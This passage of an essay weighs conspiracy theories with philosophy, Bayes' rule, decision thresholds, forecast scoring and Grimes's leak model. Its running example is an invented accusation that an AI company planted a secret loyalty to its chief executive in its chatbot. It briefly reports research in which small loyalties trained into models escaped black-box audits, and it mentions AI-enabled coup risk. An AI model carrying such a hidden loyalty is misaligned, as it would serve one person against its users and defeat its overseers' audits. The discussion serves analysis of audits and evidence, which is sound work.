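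A bigger problem is that Harris's class mixes very different theories, from the theory that a hologram had replaced Joe Biden to theories that an official body hid its own mistakes. Harris replies that people have to look at the details to tell the preposterous theories from the others, and that his argument is about what to think before they look. But anyone who hears a theory already knows some of its details. The columnist's readers know straight away that she is accusing a company of tampering with its own product, so they can compare her claim with earlier accusations of that kind rather than with the hologram theory.

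Harris's argument doesn't yet apply to Northlake. He counts an allegation as a conspiracy theory only if it conflicts with a clear expert consensus. If no outsider has examined the chatbot, there is probably no such consensus, only a denial from the company. If several outside teams later searched the model thoroughly and agreed that it had no hidden loyalty, the columnist would be contradicting the experts, and the poor record of people who do so would count against her.

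### The moral cost of an accusation

In *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, Stokes (2018) agrees that strict generalism fails. But he thinks conspiracy theorising is also a social practice, with a history and a stock of familiar explanations, and that this gives people some reason to reject certain kinds of claim. For example, people have accused one small group after another of secretly controlling the press. Someone who hears this accusation made against a new group may reasonably wonder whether the accuser is repeating an old story with only the names changed.

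Stokes's other reason is moral. Alleging a conspiracy means accusing people, and he thinks this is morally serious enough that everyone has an obligation to be reticent about even entertaining such theories. He calls his position "reluctant particularism" and expects it to rule out a great many theories as candidates for serious investigation. In the Northlake case, the columnist has publicly accused three engineers of betraying everyone who uses their chatbot, and if she is wrong, she may have ruined their careers.

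Basham considers this a return to generalism. He is right to object if the harm a false accusation would do is supposed to make a theory less credible, because that harm does not affect whether the accusation is false. But it is a reason to take care over how to raise the suspicion. The columnist could have called for an outside audit of Northlake's chatbot without alleging that anyone had tampered with it. Warnings like *AI-Enabled Coups*, which accuse nobody, carry hardly any risk of this harm. Holding back an accusation also has a drawback, since it protects a guilty chief executive as well as innocent engineers.

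The two sides came closer to explaining why they disagree in an email exchange published as *Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists, Part III* (Dentith and Stokes 2024). Stokes couldn't recall many instances of conspiracy theorists deciding that a significant event was probably innocent after all. Dentith had come to think that they disagreed largely about what trust is, especially the trust people extend by default. This fits the Northlake case. Before seeing any evidence, a reader who normally trusts AI companies will find the accusation outrageous, while one who doesn't will find it unsurprising.

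### Noordhof's four features

Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, doesn't defend suspicion of every theory about a conspiracy. He identifies four features and argues that it is prima facie wrong to believe a theory that has any of them. By this he means that the feature counts against believing the theory, though good enough evidence can outweigh it. The more of the features a theory has, the more they should worry people:

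1. The theory runs counter to a well-supported official story. It isn't enough that it contradicts the official story. The relevant experts, whom society accredits as such, must also support that story.
2. The theory is contrary to the preponderance of appropriately independent relevant experts. Most accredited experts hold a view that can't be true if the theory is true. If one expert believes something only because another does, they don't both count.
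3. Its supporters practise counterevidence neutralisation. They invariably respond to contrary evidence by adjusting the theory or their background assumptions, while keeping the central claims and identifying nothing new that would test the adjustment.
4. The theory lacks explanatory constraint. It explains events by whatever motives and abilities would fit them, without the close acquaintance, or the mass of observation and supporting testimony, that could justify attributing those motives and abilities to particular people.

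Noordhof uses gossip to illustrate the lack of explanatory constraint. Friends can nearly always find a motive that makes sense of what an acquaintance did, and finding one feels like insight. But psychologists still can't explain individual behaviour in much detail, and people tend to assume that others could have done almost anything. So sensible gossips treat their explanation as an intriguing hypothesis and don't quite believe it. Noordhof thinks people should be even more careful when they guess at the motives of shadowy strangers.

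He also explains how a feature of a theory can be a reason not to believe it without being ordinary evidence that it is false. For example, someone who learns that she was exhausted when she reached a conclusion has a reason to distrust it, whatever the conclusion was. When most experts reject a theory, their opinion is evidence against it, but it is similarly a sign that something may have gone wrong in the reasoning that led to it. Noordhof blames only believers who are at least dimly aware of such features, so he wouldn't blame a patient who believed a theory about vaccines because a trusted doctor had passed it on.

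Dentith accepts that some features make a theory suspicious but, according to Noordhof, treats them only as reasons to investigate other theories first. Noordhof thinks people can decide not to believe a theory without investigating it. Not believing it doesn't mean deciding that it is false, so they can still give it some credence, and society can ask particular institutions or journalists to look into it. Addison and Dentith object to any attempt to pick out a suspect feature because some theories with that feature turn out to be true. This objection has little force against Noordhof, who also says that some of these theories turn out to be true.

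By Noordhof's standards, the columnist's readers shouldn't believe her, even though her theory has few of the features. Northlake's unsupported denial isn't a well-supported official story, and no independent experts have contradicted her. But if she has inferred the plot from the chief executive's well-known love of power, her theory already lacks explanatory constraint. She may also neutralise counterevidence, depending on how she responds if an audit finds nothing. She might say that the auditors were in on it, without offering a way to check. Or she might say that the loyalty appears only when the chatbot handles documents about the chief executive's shareholding, and tell the auditors how to test for that. Both responses adjust her theory, but only the second gives the auditors a test that could prove her wrong.

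### "True versions are not telling"

In a July 2026 talk, Dentith and Pigden (2026) argued, with Harris as their example, that no generalist account is both correct and strong enough to matter. Generalists often say that they recommend only an initial doubt, which evidence can overcome. Dentith and Pigden think that this is too weak to justify the dismissive attitude that generalists, including Harris, go on to encourage, and that any version strong enough to justify it would be false.

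The charge is fair against anyone who goes straight from "probably false" to "not worth checking". But dismissing a theory can mean not believing it, believing that it is false or refusing to investigate it. An initial doubt justifies not believing the columnist, but whether it also justifies not investigating depends on the person's role. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* points out that few people are competent to evaluate the evidence for such theories, so nearly everyone who rejects one relies on somebody else's word. An ordinary reader can sensibly ignore the Northlake column until an auditor or a reporter finds something, but a regulator responsible for Northlake can't. So a modest generalism can be true and useful for most people most of the time, although Dentith and Pigden are right that it gives no reason to leave the chatbot unexamined.

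The dilemma is more awkward for Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*. They agree with Boudry and Napolitano that the dispute as it stands is merely verbal, and try to revive it by analysing the ordinary concept of a conspiracy theory. They propose that, by definition, conspiracy theories are undermined by the testimony of epistemic superiors, people better placed to know, and generalism follows. But then a reader would have to find out whether someone better placed to know had contradicted the Northlake claim before they could tell whether it was a conspiracy theory. A reader who found such a contradiction would already have the reason for doubt, so the label would add nothing.

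### When the experts disagree or work for the company

Harris, Noordhof, and Thorpe and Kallestrup all count conflict with experts against a theory. Particularists do too, if the experts are genuine. Dentith objects that genuine authorities are hard to tell from ostensible ones, and that Harris lumps political and journalistic authorities together with genuine experts. This is a serious difficulty with AI, because many of the people who know most about a company's models work for the company.

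Researchers anywhere can study whether a developer could hide a loyalty in a model and whether an audit would find it, but only people with access to Northlake's model and records can tell whether Northlake has hidden one. Even if every researcher agreed that such tampering was possible, they might not know whether it had happened. Experts also disagree about how soon AI could help someone take over a country, just as the AI Futures Project and Kapoor's group disagree about the pace of change. Siding with either group therefore doesn't defy an expert consensus, but their disagreement doesn't support an accusation against Northlake either.

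Noordhof requires experts to be independent, meaning that they formed their beliefs separately. This helps in judging how much weight their number adds. If forty Northlake employees say the chatbot is clean because they all read the same internal report, their agreement adds little to the report. But forty people who checked separately would meet the requirement even if they shared an employer and a reason to keep quiet. Their interest in the answer is a further reason for caution, which his definition doesn't cover.

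Noordhof makes an exception for governments that have so much control over who counts as an expert that only certain views get promoted. Under such a government, contradicting the official story no longer counts against a theory. The same reasoning could extend to a company that chooses its own auditors and decides what they may publish. But Noordhof insists that people need a reason to think they live under such a government, and that being unable to rule it out isn't enough. Likewise, a critic of Northlake would need to point to something like a contract that lets the company suppress an auditor's findings. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* similarly argues that rejecting an official account is irrational only if the account really has the rigour that people credit it with, and that sometimes no official account does.

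Noordhof points out that suspicion of the authorities may be a good reason not to believe their story, but is a much poorer reason to believe a conspiracy theory instead. A reader who learns that Northlake paid for its only audit should put less weight on the audit, but the columnist still has no evidence.

The same standards apply when the powerful make the accusation. In *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories*, Shields (2022) distinguishes the conspiracy theories of dominant institutions from everyone else's and criticises generalists for concentrating on those of outsiders. If Northlake said its rivals had secretly arranged the column, that would be a conspiracy theory too, and Northlake's size and technical expertise wouldn't make it any better supported.

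### What both camps can accept

Much of the dispute disappears once people say which theories they mean. Dentith thinks particularists can accept most generalist criticisms by adding the word "some". They can agree, for example, that some conspiracy theories defy experts who deserve trust, and that some of their supporters explain away all contrary evidence. Generalists like Harris and Noordhof accept that some conspiracy theories are true and that sufficient evidence should convince anyone. Boudry and Napolitano think both sides could also agree that beliefs about conspiracies aren't typically irrational and deserve investigation on their merits, as time and resources allow. Dentith and Tsapos doubt that these two generalists can say this without contradicting themselves, since Napolitano has defined conspiracy theories as self-sealing beliefs that are irrational to hold.

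The two camps agree on much of the Northlake case. Both hold that nobody should believe the columnist on her word alone, or conclude that the chatbot is clean because her claim is a conspiracy theory. Both would give heavy weight to a thorough search by independent experts, whatever it found. If she responded to every negative result by claiming that the plot was larger, both would stop taking her seriously.

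They would still disagree about how improbable her claim should seem before anyone has examined the chatbot. Harris thinks the record of past conspiracy theories justifies starting with a low probability, but admits that nobody can determine exactly what proportion of them were false. Particularists see no reason to start with a low probability just because the claim is a conspiracy theory. In July 2026, Clarke, Dentith and Pigden (2026) were still discussing whether a position exists between these two.

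## Setting a probability, updating it and deciding when to act

The accusation against Northlake is that its chatbot, which the public already uses, is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Harris and the particularists disagree about how improbable this should seem before anyone has examined the chatbot. Putting numbers on the accusation shows when their disagreement matters. All the numbers about Northlake are illustrative.

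### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. A claim with a probability of 1 in 5 has odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns odds back into a probability, so odds of 1 to 4 give 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing the odds when new evidence arrives:

later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

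The earlier odds express the prior, which is the probability someone gives the claim before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a dog barks on 90% of nights when there is a burglar and on 30% of nights when there isn't. A bark then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the odds of a burglar tonight were 1 to 99, a bark makes them 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

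*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) calls people incoherent if their earlier odds, likelihood ratio and later odds don't fit this formula. Two coherent people can still disagree completely, because each has to estimate the earlier odds and the likelihood ratio for themselves.

### The evidence against Northlake

Suppose a reader starts by giving the claim a probability of 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. The columnist's accusation came with no evidence, so it doesn't change the odds.

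Northlake then refuses an outside audit. A guilty company has an obvious reason to refuse, but many innocent companies would also refuse, because audits cost money and expose trade secrets. If 90% of guilty companies and 60% of innocent ones would refuse, the ratio is 1.5.

Next, an anonymous insider alleges that the loyalty exists. Insiders sometimes hold grudges or misunderstand what they see. If an insider would make such an allegation in 6% of cases where it was true and 2% of cases where it was false, the ratio is 3. Ten people then repost the allegation. They know nothing more about Northlake than the reader does and would have reposted it whether or not it was true, so the ratio for their reposts is 1.

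Finally, a reporter obtains an internal document with instructions for engineers to make the chatbot protect the chief executive's interests, and experts confirm that it came from Northlake. The reader gives this a ratio of 30 rather than something higher because even an authentic document can mislead. This one could be a plan for testing an audit, and Davidson and his colleagues pointed out that honest scientists may need a disloyal model for such a test.

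| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Northlake refuses an outside audit | 1.5 | 1.5 to 199 | 0.7% |
| An anonymous insider makes the allegation | 3 | 4.5 to 199 | 2% |
| Ten people repost it | 1 | 4.5 to 199 | 2% |
| An authenticated internal document appears | 30 | 135 to 199 | 40% |

The claim started out 199 times more likely to be false than true, and all the evidence together multiplies the odds that it is true by only 135. That leaves a probability of about 40%, though many people who read the document would feel certain.

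An audit could bring the probability down again. Suppose Northlake eventually agrees to one, and the auditors use a method that detects a real loyalty 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A clean result then has a 20% chance if the loyalty exists and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is about 0.21, which lowers the probability from 40% to about 12%.

Weaker audits would change the probability much less. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small loyalties into versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely available model. With realistic amounts of access, auditors who could only give the models inputs and read their outputs failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. A clean result from such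 an audit has a ratio close to 1, so it should provide very little reassurance.

### Surprising facts

People often consider only half of the likelihood ratio. They notice that a fact would be very improbable without a plot, and conclude that there was one. Tsapos, discussing Harris's work, gives an example from September 11, 2001, when the BBC reported that Building 7 of the World Trade Center had collapsed, 26 minutes before it did. The mistake looks bizarre on the official account and less so on some conspiracy theories. Harris thinks it still doesn't show that the official account is probably wrong, and compares it to a lottery. Any given person is very unlikely to win a fair draw, but nobody concludes from a win that the draw was rigged.

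Suppose ten million people hold one lottery ticket each, and a woman named Lee wins. Her win was ten million times more probable if someone rigged the draw for her than if the draw was fair. But consider a suspicious person who thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of rigging. He had no reason to expect it to favour Lee over anyone else, so he had to divide that chance among ten million people. When he applies Bayes' rule, the two factors of ten million cancel, and the chance that someone rigged the draw is still about 1 in 1,000.

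A conspiracy theory that explains the BBC's mistake has the same weakness. It requires plotters to have told a foreign broadcaster about the collapse in advance, which would have seemed very improbable to anyone who hadn't yet heard about the mistake. Under the official account, a journalist only had to get something wrong on a chaotic day.

### Where the starting figure comes from

A prior usually comes from a comparison class, a group of similar cases in which someone can count how often the event happened. The research agenda on secret loyalties offers one possible case. In July 2025, people discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, and if so it was not a secret loyalty, which has to be deliberate. If a reader counts fifty prominent chatbots and gives a one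 in four chance that somebody at xAI did this on purpose, the prior for any one chatbot is 1/50 × 1/4, or 1 in 200. This estimate is weak because it rests on one ambiguous case and nobody has searched the other forty-nine chatbots thoroughly, but setting it out shows readers which assumptions to dispute.

Other comparison classes give other answers. A commenter in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* imagines meeting a bear. Most land mammals aren't dangerous, but most large predators are, and a bear is both. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek disagrees with the many people who think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. He argues that other views of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. So readers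 can't avoid it by calling 1 in 200 their own opinion.

For Northlake, Harris's class of theories that contradict the experts would give a very low prior, while the class of large companies that hide some kind of misconduct would give a high one. Neither matches the case well, because the first includes theories about holograms and the second consists mostly of companies with misleading accounts. A class of chatbots is small, but its members resemble the case in the way that matters. It makes sense to try several classes, drop those that differ from the case in an important way, and keep the range of priors that the rest give.

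Dentith (2016) argues in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* that how unlikely conspiracy theories seem compared with other explanations depends on what someone counts as a conspiracy or a conspiracy theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dentith also thinks people usually set the prior too low because they underestimate how common conspiracies have been.

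The right prior also depends on the time and place. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, gives the example of police who find a convenient piece of evidence. In the 1970s, when officers planted evidence more often, such a find deserved more suspicion than it does from a force with a good record. Dentith adds that knowing how much plotting goes on in a society doesn't help much in judging whether a particular theory is warranted. Basham is more pessimistic. He thinks people can't judge a conspiracy theory without assuming how conspiratorial their society is, and they can't find that out. He is right that nobody knows the exact figure, but readers can do the calculation with several priors and see whether their decision changes.

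It is easy to count evidence twice by choosing a comparison class that already includes it. A reader could start from the share of chatbots that have a secret loyalty, or from the share of insiders' allegations against technology companies that proved true. Both are reasonable starting points, but the second already takes the allegation into account, so a reader who starts there and then multiplies by 3 for the allegation has counted it twice.

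### Plots that nobody has found

Known conspiracies are a biased sample because they exclude the ones that stayed secret. Tsapos quotes David Coady's argument against the common belief that conspiracies usually get exposed. Coady points out that nobody can name a secret that is still being kept, however many there are, so nobody can calculate what fraction came out. Tsapos makes the same objection to estimates of how long secrets last, which rely on plots that were exposed. The known cases may also be unusual in other ways, for example because clumsy plotters are probably easier to catch.

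Researchers can sometimes correct for this. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) did so in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Its clients needed new auditors, while regulators, investors and reporters examined them much more closely than other companies. This extra scrutiny uncovered three times as much fraud at the former Andersen clients as elsewhere, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

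Suppose, to use invented figures, that investigators found fraud at 9% of the former clients and 3% of other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest to begin with, at least 9% of the other companies were also committing fraud, so investigators normally catch at most a third of it. The closer look at the former clients probably missed some cases too, so the true share is probably smaller. Dyck and his co-authors estimate that, on average, 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. Their definition of fraud includes alleged misconduct. The reasoning would fail if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest.

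This study is a good model for AI, though its 10% figure is not a prior for secret loyalties. It was possible because companies that had not been chosen for looking guilty came under close scrutiny. A government could arrange such scrutiny deliberately by choosing AI developers at random for a full audit. If the auditors' methods worked, the share of audits that found a secret loyalty would be a far better prior than one based on Grok.

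### Added details

Adding a detail to a claim makes it less probable, because one more thing has to be true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the claim that A and B took part in a conspiracy can't be more likely than the claim that A did.

The columnist's full story was that the chief executive and three engineers built the loyalty together to influence an election. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that the loyalty exists, a 1 in 2 chance that these people built it if it does, and a 1 in 5 chance that they wanted to influence an election if they did. The full story then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true. It may still feel more convincing than the claim that the loyalty exists, because it names people and gives them a motive.

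If the insider says that the loyalty appears only when someone uploads the chief executive's share certificates, the allegation becomes more specific and so less probable at first. But if an auditor uploads them and the chatbot's advice changes, the allegation becomes far more probable, because an insider who had made the story up would be very unlikely to have guessed the trigger.

Alternative routes to an outcome raise its probability, whereas added details lower it. In his AXRP interview, Davidson explained his 10% risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by supposing that a couple of the necessary steps had a chance of about 40% each. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company's leaders or the head of state could stage the coup. He was right to consider combining the two routes, because if each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the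 chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

### Reports that share a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only safe if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. If a reader treated each of the ten reposts as coming from a separate insider, with a ratio of 3, they would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. The probability would jump from 2% to 99.9%, although nobody had learned anything new about Northlake. Even a ratio of 1.5 for each repost would raise it to 54%.

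A second insider's account would warrant a ratio well above 1 if she had examined the training records herself, but hardly any more than a repost if she had only heard the story from the first insider. A reader therefore has to ask how each person learned what they report.

The document could have the same problem. The calculation that gives 40% assumes that the insider hadn't seen it. If the insider made the allegation only because they had read the document, the allegation adds almost nothing once the document is public. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 30, or 45, and the probability is 18%.

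### How much the starting figure matters

The same evidence leads to very different conclusions from different priors:

| Prior | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19% | 88% |
| 1 in 200 | 2% | 40% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 1.3% |

A reader who starts at 1 in 20 ends up fairly confident that Northlake is guilty, while one who starts at 1 in 10,000 remains almost sure that it isn't. Both have used the evidence correctly, and more of it would bring them closer together. A second document with a ratio of 30, from a source unconnected with the first, would raise their probabilities of guilt to 99.5% and 29%. A third such document would raise them to nearly 100% and 92%.

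### When to act

People can act on a claim before it is probable. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors who treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy, because it is very toxic.

A short calculation gives the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is true, compared with doing nothing, and let C be the cost of acting if it is false. Acting brings a benefit of B with probability p and a cost of C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

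pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C/(B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule in a slightly different form and credits it to the doctors Pauker and Kassirer.

For a regulator considering a confidential inquiry into Northlake, suppose C is 1, for some wasted staff time, and B is 100, for catching a secret loyalty early. The threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. A public accusation could ruin innocent engineers, the harm that worried Stokes, so suppose C is 30. B is perhaps 20, because an inquiry could deal with most of the problem without an accusation. The threshold is then 30/50, or 60%.

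A regulator who started at 1 in 200 should therefore open an inquiry after the insider's allegation, when the probability is 2%, even if the regulator thinks Northlake is probably innocent. The regulator still shouldn't accuse anyone at 40%. Once the document appears, all four probabilities in the last column are above 1%, so readers whose priors differ 500-fold should all want an inquiry. Only the one who started at 1 in 20 could support an accusation.

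*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the same two doctors, has two thresholds, one for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without further tests. Both depend partly on how reliable and how risky the test is, just as the threshold in the Northlake case depends partly on how reliable and how risky the inquiry is. The benefit of 100 assumes that an inquiry would find a loyalty if there was one. If the auditors could only chat with the model and had a 10% chance of finding it, the benefit would fall to about 10 and the threshold would rise to 9%. If the probability of a loyalty was 2%, the regulator would then do better to seek access to the training records first.

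People can also weigh the same harms differently, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this to their formula. If the regulator gives the harm of a false accusation twice as much weight, C rises from 30 to 60 and the threshold for accusing someone rises to 75%.

### Claims with enormous stakes

The threshold rule seems to have the absurd consequence that anyone could force an inquiry just by describing a big enough disaster. Suppose someone with no evidence warns that Northlake's chatbot will enslave humanity, and puts the benefit of stopping it at 100 million. The threshold for an inquiry falls to about 1 in 100 million, and it is hard to be confident that any claim is less likely than that.

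Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces it to a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

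The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", by which the prior for such a claim should shrink as the number of people it would affect grows, because few people are ever in a position to decide the fate of billions. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's criticism that this could penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. For example, very few people have as much influence as the heads of leading AI companies, but anyone can see that they have it, so a sceptic can't dismiss a warning about them just because such influence is rare.

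*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates. This is good advice for regulators too. A rough estimate of 100 million in benefits is more likely to be too high than too low, so the regulator should use a lower figure. How much lower is a matter of judgment, and a large enough promised benefit might still outweigh the correction.

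The absurd result also comes from making B enormous while leaving C at 1. If a thousand people send in stories about the end of the world and the regulator can investigate only five, C includes the harm from passing over a better-supported story to investigate a baseless one. Drastic measures can also do enormous harm themselves. Suppose a government considers seizing Northlake to prevent a coup. B might be a million if the warning is true, but if it is false, the government may have created the concentration of power it feared, and C is perhaps 500,000. The threshold for acting is then a probability of one in three. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that a very carefully designed central AI project could reduce the risk of a coup, but that several regulated projects would probably reduce it further.

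None of this completely solves the problem. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who relies not on magic but on plausible facts about humanity's long future and a tiny chance that buying him a pint will affect it. When a probability is so small that nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, the rule's answer depends on a guess, and it seems reasonable to ignore it. But a low probability alone isn't a reason to dismiss a warning. One argument on the EA Forum is that people vote even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election. The 2% for Northlake is far higher than the chance of casting a deciding vote, and it comes from evidence that others can check.

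### Predictions that can be scored

The columnist might warn that Northlake's chatbot serves its boss and that the truth will come out. Nobody could show she was wrong, because she hasn't said when it will come out or what would count as proof. Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States has a similar weakness, since he gave no date for it. To make a warning testable, its author has to name an event, a deadline, a way to decide whether the event happened, and a probability.

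In this invented example, the columnist and a reporter who doubts her both make three predictions:

| Prediction | Columnist | Reporter |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, Northlake will give an outside auditor its full training records | 20% | 60% |
| By 30 September 2027, a second employee with first-hand knowledge will give the regulator a signed statement supporting the allegation | 60% | 5% |
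| By 31 December 2027, a published test will find that the chatbot favours the chief executive's businesses over similar ones in at least 70 of 100 paired questions | 80% | 10% |

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far such probabilities were from what happened. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

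Suppose Northlake hands over its records, but no second employee comes forward and no test finds any favouritism. The columnist's score is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.64)/3, or 0.55, and the reporter's is (0.16 + 0.0025 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.06. If all three outcomes had been reversed, the columnist would have scored 0.08 and the reporter 0.69.

Exaggerating cannot improve a person's expected score. If someone believes an event has probability q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A columnist who thinks the probability is 30% but writes 80% to get attention should expect a worse score than if they had written 30%.

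Three predictions are too few to judge anyone by, especially when all of them concern one company. The Brier score is also a poor way to compare forecasts of rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a coup a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, and none happens, their scores differ by only 0.0001. It is more useful to score predictions about the steps that would come first, such as whether an army will buy most of its AI systems from one supplier by a certain date.

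Some warnings also prevent what they predict. If the columnist's article leads to a law that forces Northlake to fix its chatbot before anyone tests it, her third prediction will fail even if she was right about the loyalty. She can allow for this by cancelling the prediction if such a law passes. She should write down that condition when she makes the prediction, so that she can't add it later as an excuse.

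## How many people would have to keep the secret

The columnist predicts that a second Northlake employee will come forward, because she assumes that people who share a secret eventually talk. Sceptics use the same assumption to argue against conspiracy theories: if a plot were real, someone would have talked by now. Ross calls this the argument from loose lips in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. Its strength depends mostly on how many people would have to keep quiet, and for how long.

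### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turns the argument into a formula. He assumes that conspirators generally try to keep their secret, that a leak from any one of them, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole plot, and that leaks are rare and independent of each other. He leaves out the possibility that outsiders discover the plot.

Let p be the probability that any one conspirator leaks in a given year, and let N be the number of conspirators. Each of them stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in a year, which Grimes calls φ (the Greek letter phi), is therefore

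φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. The standard formula for rare, independent events gives the probability L that the plot has leaked within t years:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

The constant e is about 2.718. Unless the group is very large, φ almost equals p × N, so doubling the number of people raises the risk about as much as doubling the time.

Grimes estimated p from three conspiracies that came to light. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it came out, and solved the formula for p.

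| Case | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

To favor the conspirators, Grimes used the lowest rate, which gives each of them about a 1 in 245,000 chance of leaking per year. He then applied it to popular theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the moon landings were fake, the chance of a leak would have reached 95% within 3.7 years. It would have reached 95% in 3.2 years if the staff of eight drug companies had been hiding a cancer cure, and in about 35 years if two public health bodies with 22,000 staff had been covering up vaccine dangers.

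### A small plot and a large one

Suppose that Northlake's chief executive and three engineers try to keep their secret for ten years. At Grimes's lowest rate, φ is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^4, or about 0.000016, so tφ is 0.00016 and L, the chance that the secret gets out, is about 0.02%. If the plot needed 100,000 people, φ would be 0.336, tφ would be 3.36 and the chance would be 97%.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in ten years, lowest rate | Chance of a leak in ten years, FBI rate |
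|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 97% | over 99.9% |

At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a thousand people have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. That doesn't support his conclusion that conspiracies of a thousand people or more "quickly become untenable". He reaches it by treating a plot as unviable once the chance of a leak passes 5%. A risk of that size might worry a cautious plotter, but a sceptic can't rule out a plot unless the chance of a leak is close to 100%.

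The formula is more useful for working out how much silence should count as evidence. Ten years without a leak are almost certain if there is no plot, because there is nothing to leak, and have a probability of 1 − L if there is one. The likelihood ratio for ten years of silence is therefore about 0.03 for a plot of 100,000 people, which makes the odds of such a plot about 29 times lower. For a plot of four people the ratio is 0.9998, so silence leaves the odds almost unchanged.

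Even a ratio of 0.03 isn't always decisive. Ross points out that a believer can accept that a big secret would be hard to keep and still think other evidence outweighs this, just as someone who has checked her lottery ticket can believe she won despite the odds. A document as strong as the one in the Northlake case, with a ratio of 30, would cancel out the silence of 100,000 people. So anyone who uses the argument from loose lips still has to look at the rest of the evidence.

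### Two mathematical problems

Grimes also considered plots whose members gradually die. His curves for the chance that such a plot had leaked rose and then fell, which would mean that a leaked plot could become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment posted on the journal's website three days after publication, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk from each moment instead of applying the final year's low risk to the whole period. This raises the estimated chance that a shrinking group will leak. It doesn't change the figures above, which are all for groups that stay the same size.

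The other problem is that the formula makes very large plots look less likely to leak than they are. Since φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula never allows for more than one leak a year on average. Even if everyone on Earth were in on the plot, the chance of a leak would take three years to reach 95%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks instead, and finds that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. With yearly steps, the same plot would take just over three years. The choice of unit shouldn't matter, and for a few thousand people it hardly does. Fixing the problem for very large groups strengthens the case against a faked moon landing.

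### Who counts as a conspirator

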